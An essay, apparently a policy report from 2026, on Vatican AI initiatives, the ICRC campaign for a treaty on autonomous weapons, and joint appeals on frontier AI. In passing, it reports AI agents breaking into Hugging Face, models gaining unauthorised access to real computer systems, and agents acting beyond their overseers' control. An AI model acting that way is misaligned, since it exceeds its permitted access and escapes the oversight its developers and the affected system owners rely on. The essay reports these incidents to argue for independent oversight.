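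Seven bodies send representatives to the commission: the departments for human development, doctrine, culture and education, and communication, and the pontifical academies for life, sciences and social sciences. *Pope Leo XIV* (2026), from the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, lists the Secretariat of State, the Secretariat for the Economy and the government of Vatican City as observers. The Secretariat of State conducts the Holy See's diplomacy, so the office that would negotiate an AI treaty is only an observer. This suggests that the Vatican designed the commission to coordinate its own work rather than to negotiate with governments.

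The Vatican's AI commission exists to help its members exchange information about AI projects and about policies on using AI within the Holy See. It also promises to keep in touch with experts and help local churches. The human development department coordinates it for the first year, after which the Pope may renew the arrangement or give the job to another member for a year (ZENIT, *Pope Leo XIV establishes a Vatican commission on AI*, 2026). Rotation spreads responsibility among departments that might otherwise compete, but it will make it harder for any of them to build expertise.

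The commission's members first met on 17 June and compared their existing projects. Possible first steps were a map of Vatican initiatives on AI, guidelines for using AI within the Holy See and perhaps a website, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026). The members planned to meet again in mid-July. On 24 November, the dicastery's AI news page still had only two items about the commission, one on its creation and one on the June meeting.

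Czerny has been more visible. He has urged European politicians and bishops to respond more clearly to warnings that advanced models might escape human control. LB.ua's *Очільник Ватиканської комісії з питань штучного інтелекту не користується технологією* (2026) reports that he told a Politico podcast in September that he had not yet used AI in his work because he hadn't had time. He added that he felt a moral duty to try it. The admission suggests that the Vatican is far from being able to judge AI systems, though it matters less because the commission doesn't claim to do so.

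### The meeting of 30 October 2026

The commission's most important outside meeting so far took place in the Vatican on 30 October. The Pontifical Academy for Life organised it with the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2017 Asilomar AI principles. Vatican News' *IA, llamamiento a favor de las normas y la responsabilidad humana* lists among the participants the institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark; Stuart Russell, a co-founder of IDAIS; the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus; and Valérie Pisano, who heads the Canadian AI research institute Mila. None of the four works for a frontier developer or a government.

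The partnership with the institute influenced who spoke and what they discussed. The institute campaigns against the race to build ever more powerful AI, and the day ended with a short film it had helped make about such a race. Russell told the meeting that developers should stop trying to build machines more capable than humans. Others stressed work, schools and inequality, and Vatican News reports that the researchers' assessments still differed at the end. But few of the best-known guests would have agreed that AI will spread slowly and that existing institutions can cope.

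Leo received about twenty of the participants that morning, and the Vatican published his remarks in Italian as *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026). He said that the future of AI depends on human choices, including the choice to reject some applications. He described machines as tools, not persons, and warned that giving them legal personality could leave people who are harmed facing "a faceless entity". He said that decisions about life, liberty and the use of force must stay under human control, and he encouraged governments to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He also said that AI should serve the common good.

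His last point, perhaps the most urgent in his view, was that people already know many of the ethical principles that should guide AI and now need institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026) quotes his demand for "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability", with remedies for harm. These measures cover most of what was missing when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

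He is right that general principles are plentiful, but people tend to stop agreeing on them when they have to apply them. The Rome Call's signatories all favour impartiality, for example, but have not settled which kind a bank should aim for. Governments that agree on keeping AI under human control may still disagree about how much risk to accept. So an international institution would have to settle some questions of principle as well as carry out shared principles, and governments will be more reluctant to give it that power.

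Czerny asked the meeting who should do what in practice, and Vatican News reports no answer. Paolo Benanti, the Franciscan who popularised "algorethics", said that experts now want binding rules, institutions able to verify compliance, and a person accountable for every decision involving a machine. Czerny later spoke about the encyclical at a European forum on AI on 19 November (Vatican News, *La IA debe ser un instrumento para lograr el bien común*, 2026). He has also warned of AI's part in new forms of slavery (Catholic Culture, *Cardinal Czerny warns of 'new forms of slavery' in AI age*). These speeches spread the encyclical's message but don't settle who should do what.

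### Whether papal teaching moves opinion

The best evidence about the influence of encyclicals comes from *Laudato Si'*, in which Pope Francis called climate change largely man-made and a moral problem. He published it in June 2015, six months before the UN climate conference in Paris. Several teams of American researchers measured its effect on public opinion.

Nan Li, Joseph Hilgard and colleagues, working with the Annenberg Public Policy Center, used telephone surveys of 1,381 adults shortly before the publication of Laudato si', Pope Francis's 2015 environmental encyclical, and 1,374 shortly after. They found no broad rise in concern about climate change. Liberals who had heard of the encyclical were more concerned than liberals who had not, while conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than other conservatives. Conservative Catholics who knew about it also rated the Pope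 as less credible on climate change, which seems to be how they resolved the conflict between their church and their politics.

This doesn't prove that the encyclical polarised anyone. People who follow the news closely tend to have stronger political views, so they may have been further apart before they heard of the encyclical. Edward Maibach, Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues avoided part of this problem by surveying about 900 Americans in spring 2015 and again that autumn. In the second round, 17 percent of all respondents and 35 percent of Catholics said that the Pope had influenced their views on global warming. The share of Catholics who thought global warming was happening had risen by ten percentage points. But people are poor judges of what has influenced them, and much else happened in those months, including the Pope's visit to the United States.

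Only an experiment can isolate the Pope's effect on opinion. In a study of 1,212 American adults, Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues briefly showed some of them a picture of Pope Francis before asking about climate change. Those who saw the picture were more likely to regard climate change as a moral issue, and the effect was larger among Republicans than among Democrats. So a reminder of the Pope may appeal to conservatives even if a long public argument about his encyclical puts them off. But the experiment measured only what people said minutes later.

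A pope can affect behaviour more strongly when his subject is private conduct and his audience is mostly Catholic. John Paul II visited Brazil in October 1991, while a large national survey on health and fertility was under way. The economists Vittorio Bassi and Imran Rasul compared answers from before and after the visit and found that the share of women intending to use contraception fell by more than 40 percent. Births rose slightly nine months later. But Brazilian couples could follow John Paul II's advice on their own, whereas an ordinary reader convinced by *Magnifica Humanitas* has no control over frontier models.

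AI may be an easier subject for a pope than climate change was, because Americans had not divided over it by party to the same degree. In a 2025 Pew survey, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. If the findings on *Laudato Si'* apply, politicians could make Leo's encyclical a partisan symbol before most people have formed a view. A survey of the same people before and after May 2026 would best show whether this has happened.

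An encyclical also depends on bishops and priests to spread it. Sabrina Danielsen, Daniel DiLeo and Emily Burke read more than 12,000 columns that American bishops wrote for their diocesan newspapers between 2014 and 2019, and found that fewer than one in a hundred mentioned climate change. Three months after *Magnifica Humanitas*, The Pillar found that few American dioceses had published a policy on their own employees' use of AI, though some were working on one.

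### Whether it moves policy

*Laudato Si'* may have made it easier for some governments to agree in Paris, but the main bargain was well advanced when the encyclical appeared. The United States and China had jointly announced their climate targets seven months earlier, in November 2014, and the United States and the European Union had both submitted their formal pledges by the end of March 2015. Supporters of the encyclical often credit it with helping to bring about the Paris Agreement. Francis wanted it out before the conference, and Christiana Figueres, who ran the UN's climate secretariat, welcomed it as a moral case for action.

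Later events suggest that a pope has little influence over an unwilling government. In May 2017 Francis gave Donald Trump a copy of *Laudato Si'* at the Vatican. Eight days later Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. The Holy See did not join the agreement until 2022.

*Rerum Novarum* is a more encouraging precedent, and the one Leo has chosen. Catholics who took it seriously founded trade unions and political parties, and some wrote laws. John Ryan, an American priest, developed its remarks on fair pay into a 1906 book on the living wage and helped to draft Minnesota's minimum wage law of 1913. The encyclical was effective because organised people carried it into politics, and Leo is trying to reach such people. In August he addressed the annual meeting of a network of Catholic legislators, whose theme was AI (*Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants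 in the Meeting*, 2026). Minnesota's law came 22 years after *Rerum Novarum*, however, and a similar delay would put these legislators' AI laws in the late 2040s.

### Voices that incentives cannot bend

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a self-declared atheist, spoke at the launch of *Magnifica Humanitas*. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), he argued that every frontier developer, including Anthropic, works under commercial and geopolitical pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing, and that good intentions do not remove these pressures. He said AI therefore needs outsiders who will say when the companies are failing, and "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend".

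This is a good argument for independence, and the papacy is more independent than most institutions. A pope holds office for life, faces no voters and does not need investment from an AI company. But Olah asked for informed critics, and the Vatican's greatest weakness is its lack of information. Researchers could study the Hugging Face break-in only because OpenAI gave them its agents' transcripts. The Vatican has no such access, so it can criticise only what companies disclose or others discover. In July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Someone outside the company needed to examine what had gone wrong, and Anthropic planned to work with METR on this.

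Some people worry that such occasions benefit the companies more than the church. Fortune found it curious that the billionaire co-founder of an AI company appeared beside a pope who was warning about AI. A photograph with the Pope can help a company gain the trust of customers and governments, and the company gives up nothing in return. In an interview with the Vatican's own media, Benanti warned against "ethical washing", or appeals to ethics without binding guarantees.

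There is little sign that Anthropic's presence softened the Pope's message. Leo wrote in the encyclical that AI systems feel neither joy nor pain. At the launch, Olah told him that researchers at Anthropic had found internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and asked for continued discernment about what they mean. Five months later, Leo repeated his view and opposed legal rights for machines. Leo and Olah do agree that companies should not govern AI alone, and Wagman (2026) suggests that governments should ask what the Vatican and Silicon Valley know that governments do not. But a company can endorse outside oversight in general and still resist a particular law. The Vatican could be stricter and ask the companies it invites to commit to a specific measure, such as regular access for independent investigators.

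### Moral leadership and whom it reaches

Tegmark went further than Olah in October. Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI* reports his praise for the Vatican, which he thinks could help steer AI in humanity's favour. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic convert, told The New York Times that the church was better equipped than the American government to provide moral leadership on AI, though he did not promise that the government would follow the church's lead.

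The Pope has much less access in China. The Holy See has no diplomatic relations with Beijing, and the Communist Party supervises the Catholic Church there. Yet no norm on frontier AI can work without China. Dialogues between scientists have brought in people the Chinese leadership trusts, which a papal encyclical can hardly do.

It is also fair to ask why one religion should speak for everybody. Catholics make up less than a fifth of the world's population, and many of them disagree with the Pope on other subjects. Leo bases human dignity on the belief that God created people in his own image, which atheists and Buddhists may not share. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher who directs an ethics institute at the University of Notre Dame, thinks the church can represent people whom AI developers overlook. In The Star's *To understand Pope Leo's efforts on AI, look at the man* (2026), she recalls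 hearing in Silicon Valley that only a few hundred people matter now, namely those who build frontier models and the politicians who might regulate them. She thinks the Pope is standing up for people in Wichita, South Bend, Nairobi and Manila.

Sullivan has a point, because the church has parishes in all of those places and AI companies do not. But people in Nairobi did not choose the Pope as their representative, and he didn't consult them systematically. He can make their interests harder to ignore, but to represent them in the stronger sense, he would need a way for them to tell him he was wrong. The demand for independent oversight is easier to defend, since people can agree that a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own products without accepting Catholic theology.

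### Whether investors could supply a lever

In the Irish Examiner's *The Pope has moral power but won't set the global agenda on AI* (2026), Alex Friedman, a co-founder of the data company Novata, accepts that the Pope has moral power but doubts that the church will set the agenda. He doesn't expect governments to set it either, because the United States and China are competing and much of the developing world wants growth. He proposes that large investors do it instead, namely the sovereign wealth funds, public pension funds and endowments that manage more than $75 trillion. Because these funds own a little of everything, they would lose if a disaster damaged the whole economy, even though a single company may gain by taking risks.

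Under Friedman's plan, a founding group of these funds would agree on measures of exposure to dangerous technologies. Every asset manager who wanted the funds' money would have to report on those measures. An independent nonprofit would collect the figures, remove the names and publish benchmarks. Above certain thresholds, an independent party would have to verify the reports, and companies in high-risk fields would have to pass safety audits to get capital. The plan would cover verification and enforcement, the two functions for which Leo named no particular body.

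Friedman's best-known precedent is the set of principles that Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister on the board of General Motors, drew up in 1977 for American companies operating in South Africa under apartheid. Large investors pressed companies to adopt the principles, which influenced how those companies treated their workers. But apartheid continued, and in 1987 Sullivan gave up on his principles and called for companies to leave. By then Congress had imposed sanctions. Friedman's other precedents, a system for reporting companies' carbon emissions and an American insurers' pool of data on losses, show that investors and insurers can organise disclosure, but neither required a company to stop a profitable activity.

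The investors also have less influence than the figure of $75 trillion suggests. Friedman writes that these funds own a majority of the world economy, based on the fact that their assets equal about 70 percent of the world's yearly output. But assets are a stock and output is a yearly flow, so the comparison doesn't show that. Founders hold most of the votes at Alphabet and Meta, and both companies can pay for much of their AI work from profits. The plan would put more pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic, which have had to raise vast sums from outside. However, their investors include state-backed funds from the Gulf and Singapore, which answer to governments that want a share in AI's success. Friedman's company also sells services for collecting this kind of data from private businesses, so it might profit from the plan.

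The church could also use its purchasing power, which Friedman does not discuss. Catholic bodies run more than 5,000 hospitals and 200,000 schools worldwide, and many of them will buy AI systems. If they agreed to buy only from companies that accept independent audits, companies that refused would lose sales. The Vatican could not simply order them to do this, because dioceses and religious orders own most of these institutions and make their own decisions. But the commission already plans to write guidelines on AI for the Holy See, and a common purchasing standard would be a natural project for it.

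## The Red Cross and the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons

In October 2026, Pope Leo XIV encouraged governments to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, supporting a campaign that had begun in 2013. Once a person activates such a weapon, it selects and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which helped bring about the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, has asked for binding rules on autonomous weapons since 2021. It has more experience than any church or academy of turning a moral norm into law that binds states. But three weeks after the Pope spoke, governments meeting in Geneva failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty.

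### A private association with duties under treaties

Five citizens of Geneva founded the ICRC in 1863 to help wounded soldiers. They also wanted a treaty to protect the wounded, so the Swiss government invited other states to a conference, and twelve states signed the first Geneva Convention in 1864. The ICRC has prepared much of the later law of war in a similar way, by consulting experts and giving governments a draft to negotiate. Under Swiss law it is still a private association, and its governing assembly consists of up to 25 Swiss citizens who choose their own successors.

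The four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every UN member state has joined, give the International Committee of the Red Cross rights that almost no other private body has. For example, its delegates may visit prisoners of war and speak to them without witnesses. They usually report their findings privately to the detaining government, which might refuse further visits if the findings were made public.

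These rights still depend on governments' cooperation. Russia has not given the ICRC full access to Ukrainian prisoners of war, although the conventions require it. Governments also provide most of the ICRC's budget, and the United States has long been its largest donor. So when the ICRC campaigns against a weapon, it is lobbying the governments that pay for its work and let it into war zones.

### How the landmine ban got round a blocked forum

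An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or touches a tripwire, sometimes decades after a war has ended. By the early 1990s ICRC surgeons had treated thousands of mine victims and were publishing what they saw. In 1992 six organisations, including Handicap International and Human Rights Watch, started the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, with the American activist Jody Williams as its coordinator. The ICRC's president, Cornelio Sommaruga, called for a ban in February 1994, and the organisation then took the unusual step of advertising against mines.

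The Red Cross also challenged the military case for mines. In 1996 it published a study by Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier, who examined 26 conflicts since 1940 and found little evidence that mines had decided any of them. Dozens of officers from other armies endorsed his conclusions, which made it harder for defence ministries to dismiss the campaign as sentimental.

Governments first took up the problem under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members, who decide by consensus, tightened the protocol on mines in 1996 but still let armies use them under conditions on marking, detection and self-destruction.

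That October, Canada invited governments that wanted a ban to a meeting in Ottawa. At the end, the foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the diplomats by asking them to return the following year to sign a treaty. They negotiated the text in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that let a two-thirds majority settle disputes. The United States wanted an exception for Korea and a delay before the main obligations applied. The other governments refused, so the United States did not join. In December, 122 states signed, and Williams and the campaign received that year's Nobel Peace Prize.

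The mine ban treaty had 166 members by mid-2025, and they have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas never joined. A General Assembly committee endorsed the treaty in 2021 by 162 votes to none, with 20 abstentions. According to the United Nations record of the debate, India explained that it still needed mines until technology offered a substitute.

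Supporters argue that the ban also restrains states that haven't joined, by making mines disreputable. US forces laid almost no anti-personnel mines in the quarter century after 1991, which gives this some support. But Russia has used them on a large scale in Ukraine. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty because they feared a Russian attack. The ban seems to hold best among states that don't expect an invasion.

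The landmine treaty created no permanent inspection body. Researchers linked to the campaign behind it have filled much of that role since 1999 by publishing the *Landmine Monitor*, an annual country-by-country survey. A non-state body can do this because mines leave evidence that a doctor, a farmer or a photographer can find without the army's permission.

### What the ICRC would ban and what it would restrict

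The ICRC sees mines as a crude relative of autonomous weapons. In a statement to the CCW's members, it describes mines as "victim-activated weapons" whose effects are hard to predict and control. A soldier who lays a mine does not know who will step on it. Likewise, the user of an autonomous weapon sets a general description of a target but does not choose, or even know, exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

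In the position that the ICRC published on 12 May 2021, it asked states to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon:

- weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain;
- weapons designed or used to apply force against people.

It would allow other autonomous weapons, with restrictions. States would limit the types of target, for instance to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. They would also limit how long, over what area and on what scale a weapon could operate, and could confine it to places without civilians. A person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles could probably meet these conditions, but a drone that circles a town for hours and attacks anyone who resembles a soldier could not.

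The two bans have different justifications. The objection to unpredictable weapons is partly about engineering, so better testing might reduce the number of weapons that the ban covers. The objection to targeting people is mainly ethical, because the ICRC doesn't think a machine should decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. Targeting people also raises a legal concern for the ICRC. The law protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and a sensor may not recognise a raised hand or a white cloth.

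Opponents of a ban reply that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons and that machines could follow it better than frightened or angry soldiers. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has made this argument for years. If he is right that machines would be more accurate, a ban on targeting people might lead to some additional civilian deaths. Nobody has published good evidence from real battles to settle this, and greater accuracy alone would not answer the ethical objection.

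Defense One (2021) quotes Frank Sauer, a German expert on military technology, who called the ICRC's announcement "potentially game-changing" because its positions had greatly influenced the bans on mines and blinding lasers. Another expert predicted that states would argue about what "unpredictable" meant. That prediction was plausible because the ICRC's definition leaves open how much understanding is sufficient, and a general, an engineer and a judge might answer differently.

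In October 2023 the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, jointly asked states to negotiate a binding treaty by 2026. According to UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, they described machine learning as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". Their concern is reasonable, because a trained program may behave unexpectedly on a battlefield that differs from its training data, even if engineers freeze it before an army uses it. But because engineers can freeze it, the description is an exaggeration.

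### Growing demands and a steady majority

By the time of the joint appeal, governments had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for almost ten years. The appeal's supporters began to press for faster progress in the General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. A draft resolution goes first to the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then usually to the full Assembly in December. The figures below give votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

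| Year | Main request | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Secretary-General to collect states' views | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | Consultations open to all UN members | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | Completion of the Geneva text "with a view to future negotiations" | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | Negotiation of rules on autonomous weapons | 163–5–9 | Due in December |

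Small changes in these totals mean little. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* attributes the rise between the two votes of 2024 to five countries, including Botswana and Grenada, whose votes the committee had not recorded. It matters more that the majority stayed about the same size while the request grew from a survey of opinions to negotiations. By comparison, a 2025 text on the risks of AI in nuclear command passed the same committee by only 118 votes to 9, according to the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states called for an urgent treaty on autonomous weapons as early as February 2023.

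The opponents are few but important. The United States voted for the first resolution in 2023. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that by October 2026 it was voting against, together with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus, while China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those abstaining. The newspaper quotes Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher, who considers China's position deliberately ambiguous. China supports a binding treaty, but only once "conditions have matured", and it hasn't said when that would be.

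Meanwhile, a group of government experts was drafting possible rules under the CCW. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) recounts that the group's 2023 mandate was to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". That wording let the experts discuss what the rules might contain before governments decided whether to make them binding. The Dutch chair revised a single draft, known as the rolling text, after each session. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, and a year later more than 70 did.

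The May 2025 draft resembled the ICRC's plan in structure. It would have prohibited weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and required suitable human judgement and control over the rest, but it omitted the ICRC's ban on targeting people. On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a final text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that the head of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

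### The review conference of November 2026

Guterres and Spoljaric had renewed their appeal in August. The ICRC records that they wrote that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". They called the CCW's review conference in November the clearest path to negotiations. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the conference start work on a binding treaty and finish within a year. The United States proposed five years of work on a non-binding text.

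The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November, after an all-night session. It gave the expert group two years to "elaborate", by consensus, an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group may recommend making the instrument a binding protocol, but no state has promised to agree to that.

Journalists and diplomats have described this outcome very differently. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed to open formal negotiations. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, describes talks that failed because of Russian objections. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and stressed in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) that a binding treaty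 was still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

There was some progress, in that the experts must now write an instrument, whereas before they had to list elements that one might contain. But the governments that prevented a binding mandate in 2026 can prevent a binding protocol in 2028 by the same means. The campaign has so far failed to achieve what the 2023 appeal asked for, which was a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

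The fighting in Ukraine also affected the proceedings. Before the conference, Russia had fought over procedure to stop the European Union from condemning its invasion. The delegates could not agree on a new binding rule, and disagreements over procedure also prevented them from reviewing how states were carrying out the CCW's existing rules. Nakamitsu called the lack of a review "very unfortunate", according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

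### How consensus lets a few states block

Under the CCW's consensus rule, a proposal passes only if none of the 128 parties objects, so a majority of 120 has no more formal power than a majority of 70. A state that opposes a proposal doesn't have to defend its position in a vote or offer an alternative, and it can weaken the text in advance by threatening to object. The seven countries' proposal failed under this rule, with Russia, the United States and Israel as its main opponents.

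The rule is sensible because states with large arsenals are more likely to join a forum that cannot outvote them, and their membership makes its rules valuable. It has sometimes worked. In 1995 the CCW's members agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The ICRC had held meetings of experts for several years to prepare for the ban, and the United States, Russia and China all joined the protocol. In a March 2026 paper, the ICRC (2026) cites this ban and an 1868 declaration against certain exploding bullets as proof that states can act before a weapon causes suffering.

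Blinding lasers were easy to ban, however, because armies lost little by giving them up and could still use lasers to measure distance and guide bombs. The CCW's member states have adopted no new restrictions on weapons in the thirty years since they revised its rules on mines. Its only later protocol, from 2003, deals mainly with clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

Supporters of a treaty can leave the forum, as they did with mines, or take a text to the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked agreement on an arms trade treaty. Five days later its supporters put the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. After the conference of November 2026, the ICRC urged states to "find a way" to carry out what 163 of them had asked for. It did not insist that they do so in Geneva. The seven countries could issue their own invitation, as Canada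 did for a mine treaty.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably get one, but without the main producers of these weapons. The treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 states adopted by a vote in 2017, has no nuclear-armed members. The value of such a treaty depends on whether it changes how non-members behave, and the landmine ban only partly did so.

### Why mines were easier

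The campaign against landmines had three advantages: the harm was visible, governments could define what counted as a landmine, and armies could do without the weapon. Efforts to restrict autonomous weapons and frontier AI lack most of these advantages.

| | Anti-personnel mines in 1997 | Autonomous weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Thousands of amputees in dozens of countries | Reported strikes, with little proof of what the machine decided | Some known incidents, while the gravest harms are still forecasts |
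| Definable object | A device that explodes when a person comes near | A function that software can add or remove | A general-purpose system whose abilities change with each version |
| Value to its owner | Limited, according to many officers | High and growing | Very high, for both companies and states |
| Who would have to stop | Armies and mine manufacturers | Armies and many drone makers | A few companies |

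Campaigners against landmines showed the world people who had lost legs, and Princess Diana's visit to Angola in January 1997 put them on front pages around the world. A person killed by an autonomous drone looks the same as one killed by a remotely piloted drone. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) notes that public information often doesn't show how far people were involved in a particular attack. According to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, activists say armed drones have already struck targets independently in a few cases. But they cannot point to anything like the hospital wards of mine victims in the 1990s.

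The second difficulty is defining an autonomous weapon. An inspector can recognize a mine by examining it, but a drone may need a pilot's approval for each strike until someone changes a setting, and then work without it. The agreed text of September 2026 contains a definition, but applying a definition based on what a weapon does requires evidence of how its owner used it. That evidence would mostly be in military computer logs, which no outsider has a right to see.

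The greatest obstacle to a treaty is the military value of autonomy. In Ukraine both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so a drone that can finish its attack without a link is much more useful than one that can't. Autonomous weapons are also fairly cheap, so small armies and armed groups want them too. Blagden could argue that armies would lose little by giving up mines, but nobody could honestly argue the same about autonomous drones.

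Frontier AI is harder still to regulate in most respects. Governments could ban autonomous weapons that target people and keep other autonomous weapons, much as they banned blinding lasers but kept lasers for measuring distance. A frontier model that can find weaknesses in software can help repair a hospital's computers or attack them, so banning the model would remove both uses. Rules would have to cover particular capabilities, tests or uses, and developers and governments would keep arguing about where to set the limits.

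Frontier AI is easier to control than autonomous drones in one respect, because few companies develop it. Workshops in many countries can assemble an autonomous drone from commercial parts, so a treaty on drones would have to reach far more producers. But if the United States and China stayed out, as they did with the landmine treaty, even a frontier AI treaty with 160 members would not bind the main developers.

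The ICRC has begun to cite the behaviour of AI systems in its case for rules on weapons. After the November conference, it argued that these rules had become more urgent because AI systems had shown they could act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them. Laurent Gisel, the head of its weapons unit, had made a similar point about AI agents a week earlier. They are right that an agent that leaves its test environment is a bad sign for weapons that use similar technology. But the ICRC, like the Vatican, depends on companies and outside investigators for news of such incidents. Its authority on mines came largely from its own hospitals, where surgeons could count the injured without relying on manufacturers for data.

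## Joint appeals by laureates, scientists and religious leaders

A joint appeal is a public statement signed by people with different kinds of standing. Scientists can claim to understand a danger, while religious leaders, former presidents and peace campaigners can claim to judge what people should do about it. Many organisers model theirs on Bertrand Russell's 1955 manifesto. Campaigners have published several appeals about frontier AI since 2023. The most elaborate, the Rome Declaration of July 2026, came out of an assembly at the Pope's summer residence.

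### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to spend the time writing shared safety rules that outside experts would oversee. If the laboratories didn't stop quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

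The request was specific enough that compliance could be checked, and no leading company announced a pause. In May, Google said it was already training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that his company was not yet training GPT-5, but complained that the letter lacked technical detail. Musk had incorporated an AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter appeared.

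Politicians took more notice of the letter. In April a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act wrote that they found parts of it alarmist but shared its main concern. They also asked for a world summit on AI, and Britain hosted one that November. But the success of ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject, so it is hard to tell how much the letter contributed.

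The letter also divided researchers. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors, whose work appeared in the letter's first footnote, objected that talk of hypothetical disasters distracted from harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, avoided most of these disputes with a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was easy to sign and quote, partly because it didn't require any specific action. Altman signed it, as did the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament that September.

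### A deadline for red lines

Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate, announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The signatories urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers say more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations support the call. Signatories who work for frontier developers include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security. Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI, signed as a company.

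The organisers chose not to endorse any particular red line. Their website lists examples, including bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, on weapons that kill without meaningful human control, and on mass surveillance, but the definitions are left to later talks between scientists and diplomats. This made it easier to gather signatures, but it left governments fifteen months to define the red lines, which is the hardest part of the work.

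By late November 2026 governments had not reached such an agreement, and they will almost certainly miss the deadline. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that on 24 November Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, which would mean late 2027. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to WFTV, so his successor would have to pursue it. The UN's next Global Dialogue on AI Governance is due in May 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*. On 10 November a group of governments issued the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), but it is a diplomatic statement in which they "reaffirm our shared interest and common responsibility", and the campaign had asked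 for enforceable limits.

The campaign's own examples show how little has changed. The organisers point out that the United States and China have agreed not to let AI decide on a nuclear launch, and that all 193 members of UNESCO have adopted a rule against mass surveillance. Both commitments are older than the campaign, and neither has an enforcement mechanism. Governments have just set themselves a 2028 deadline on autonomous weapons.

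The United States made its opposition clear from the start. Two days after Ressa's announcement, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. Its position was the same a year later. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quotes President Trump's promise to the General Assembly about AI: "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in."

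### The statement on superintelligence
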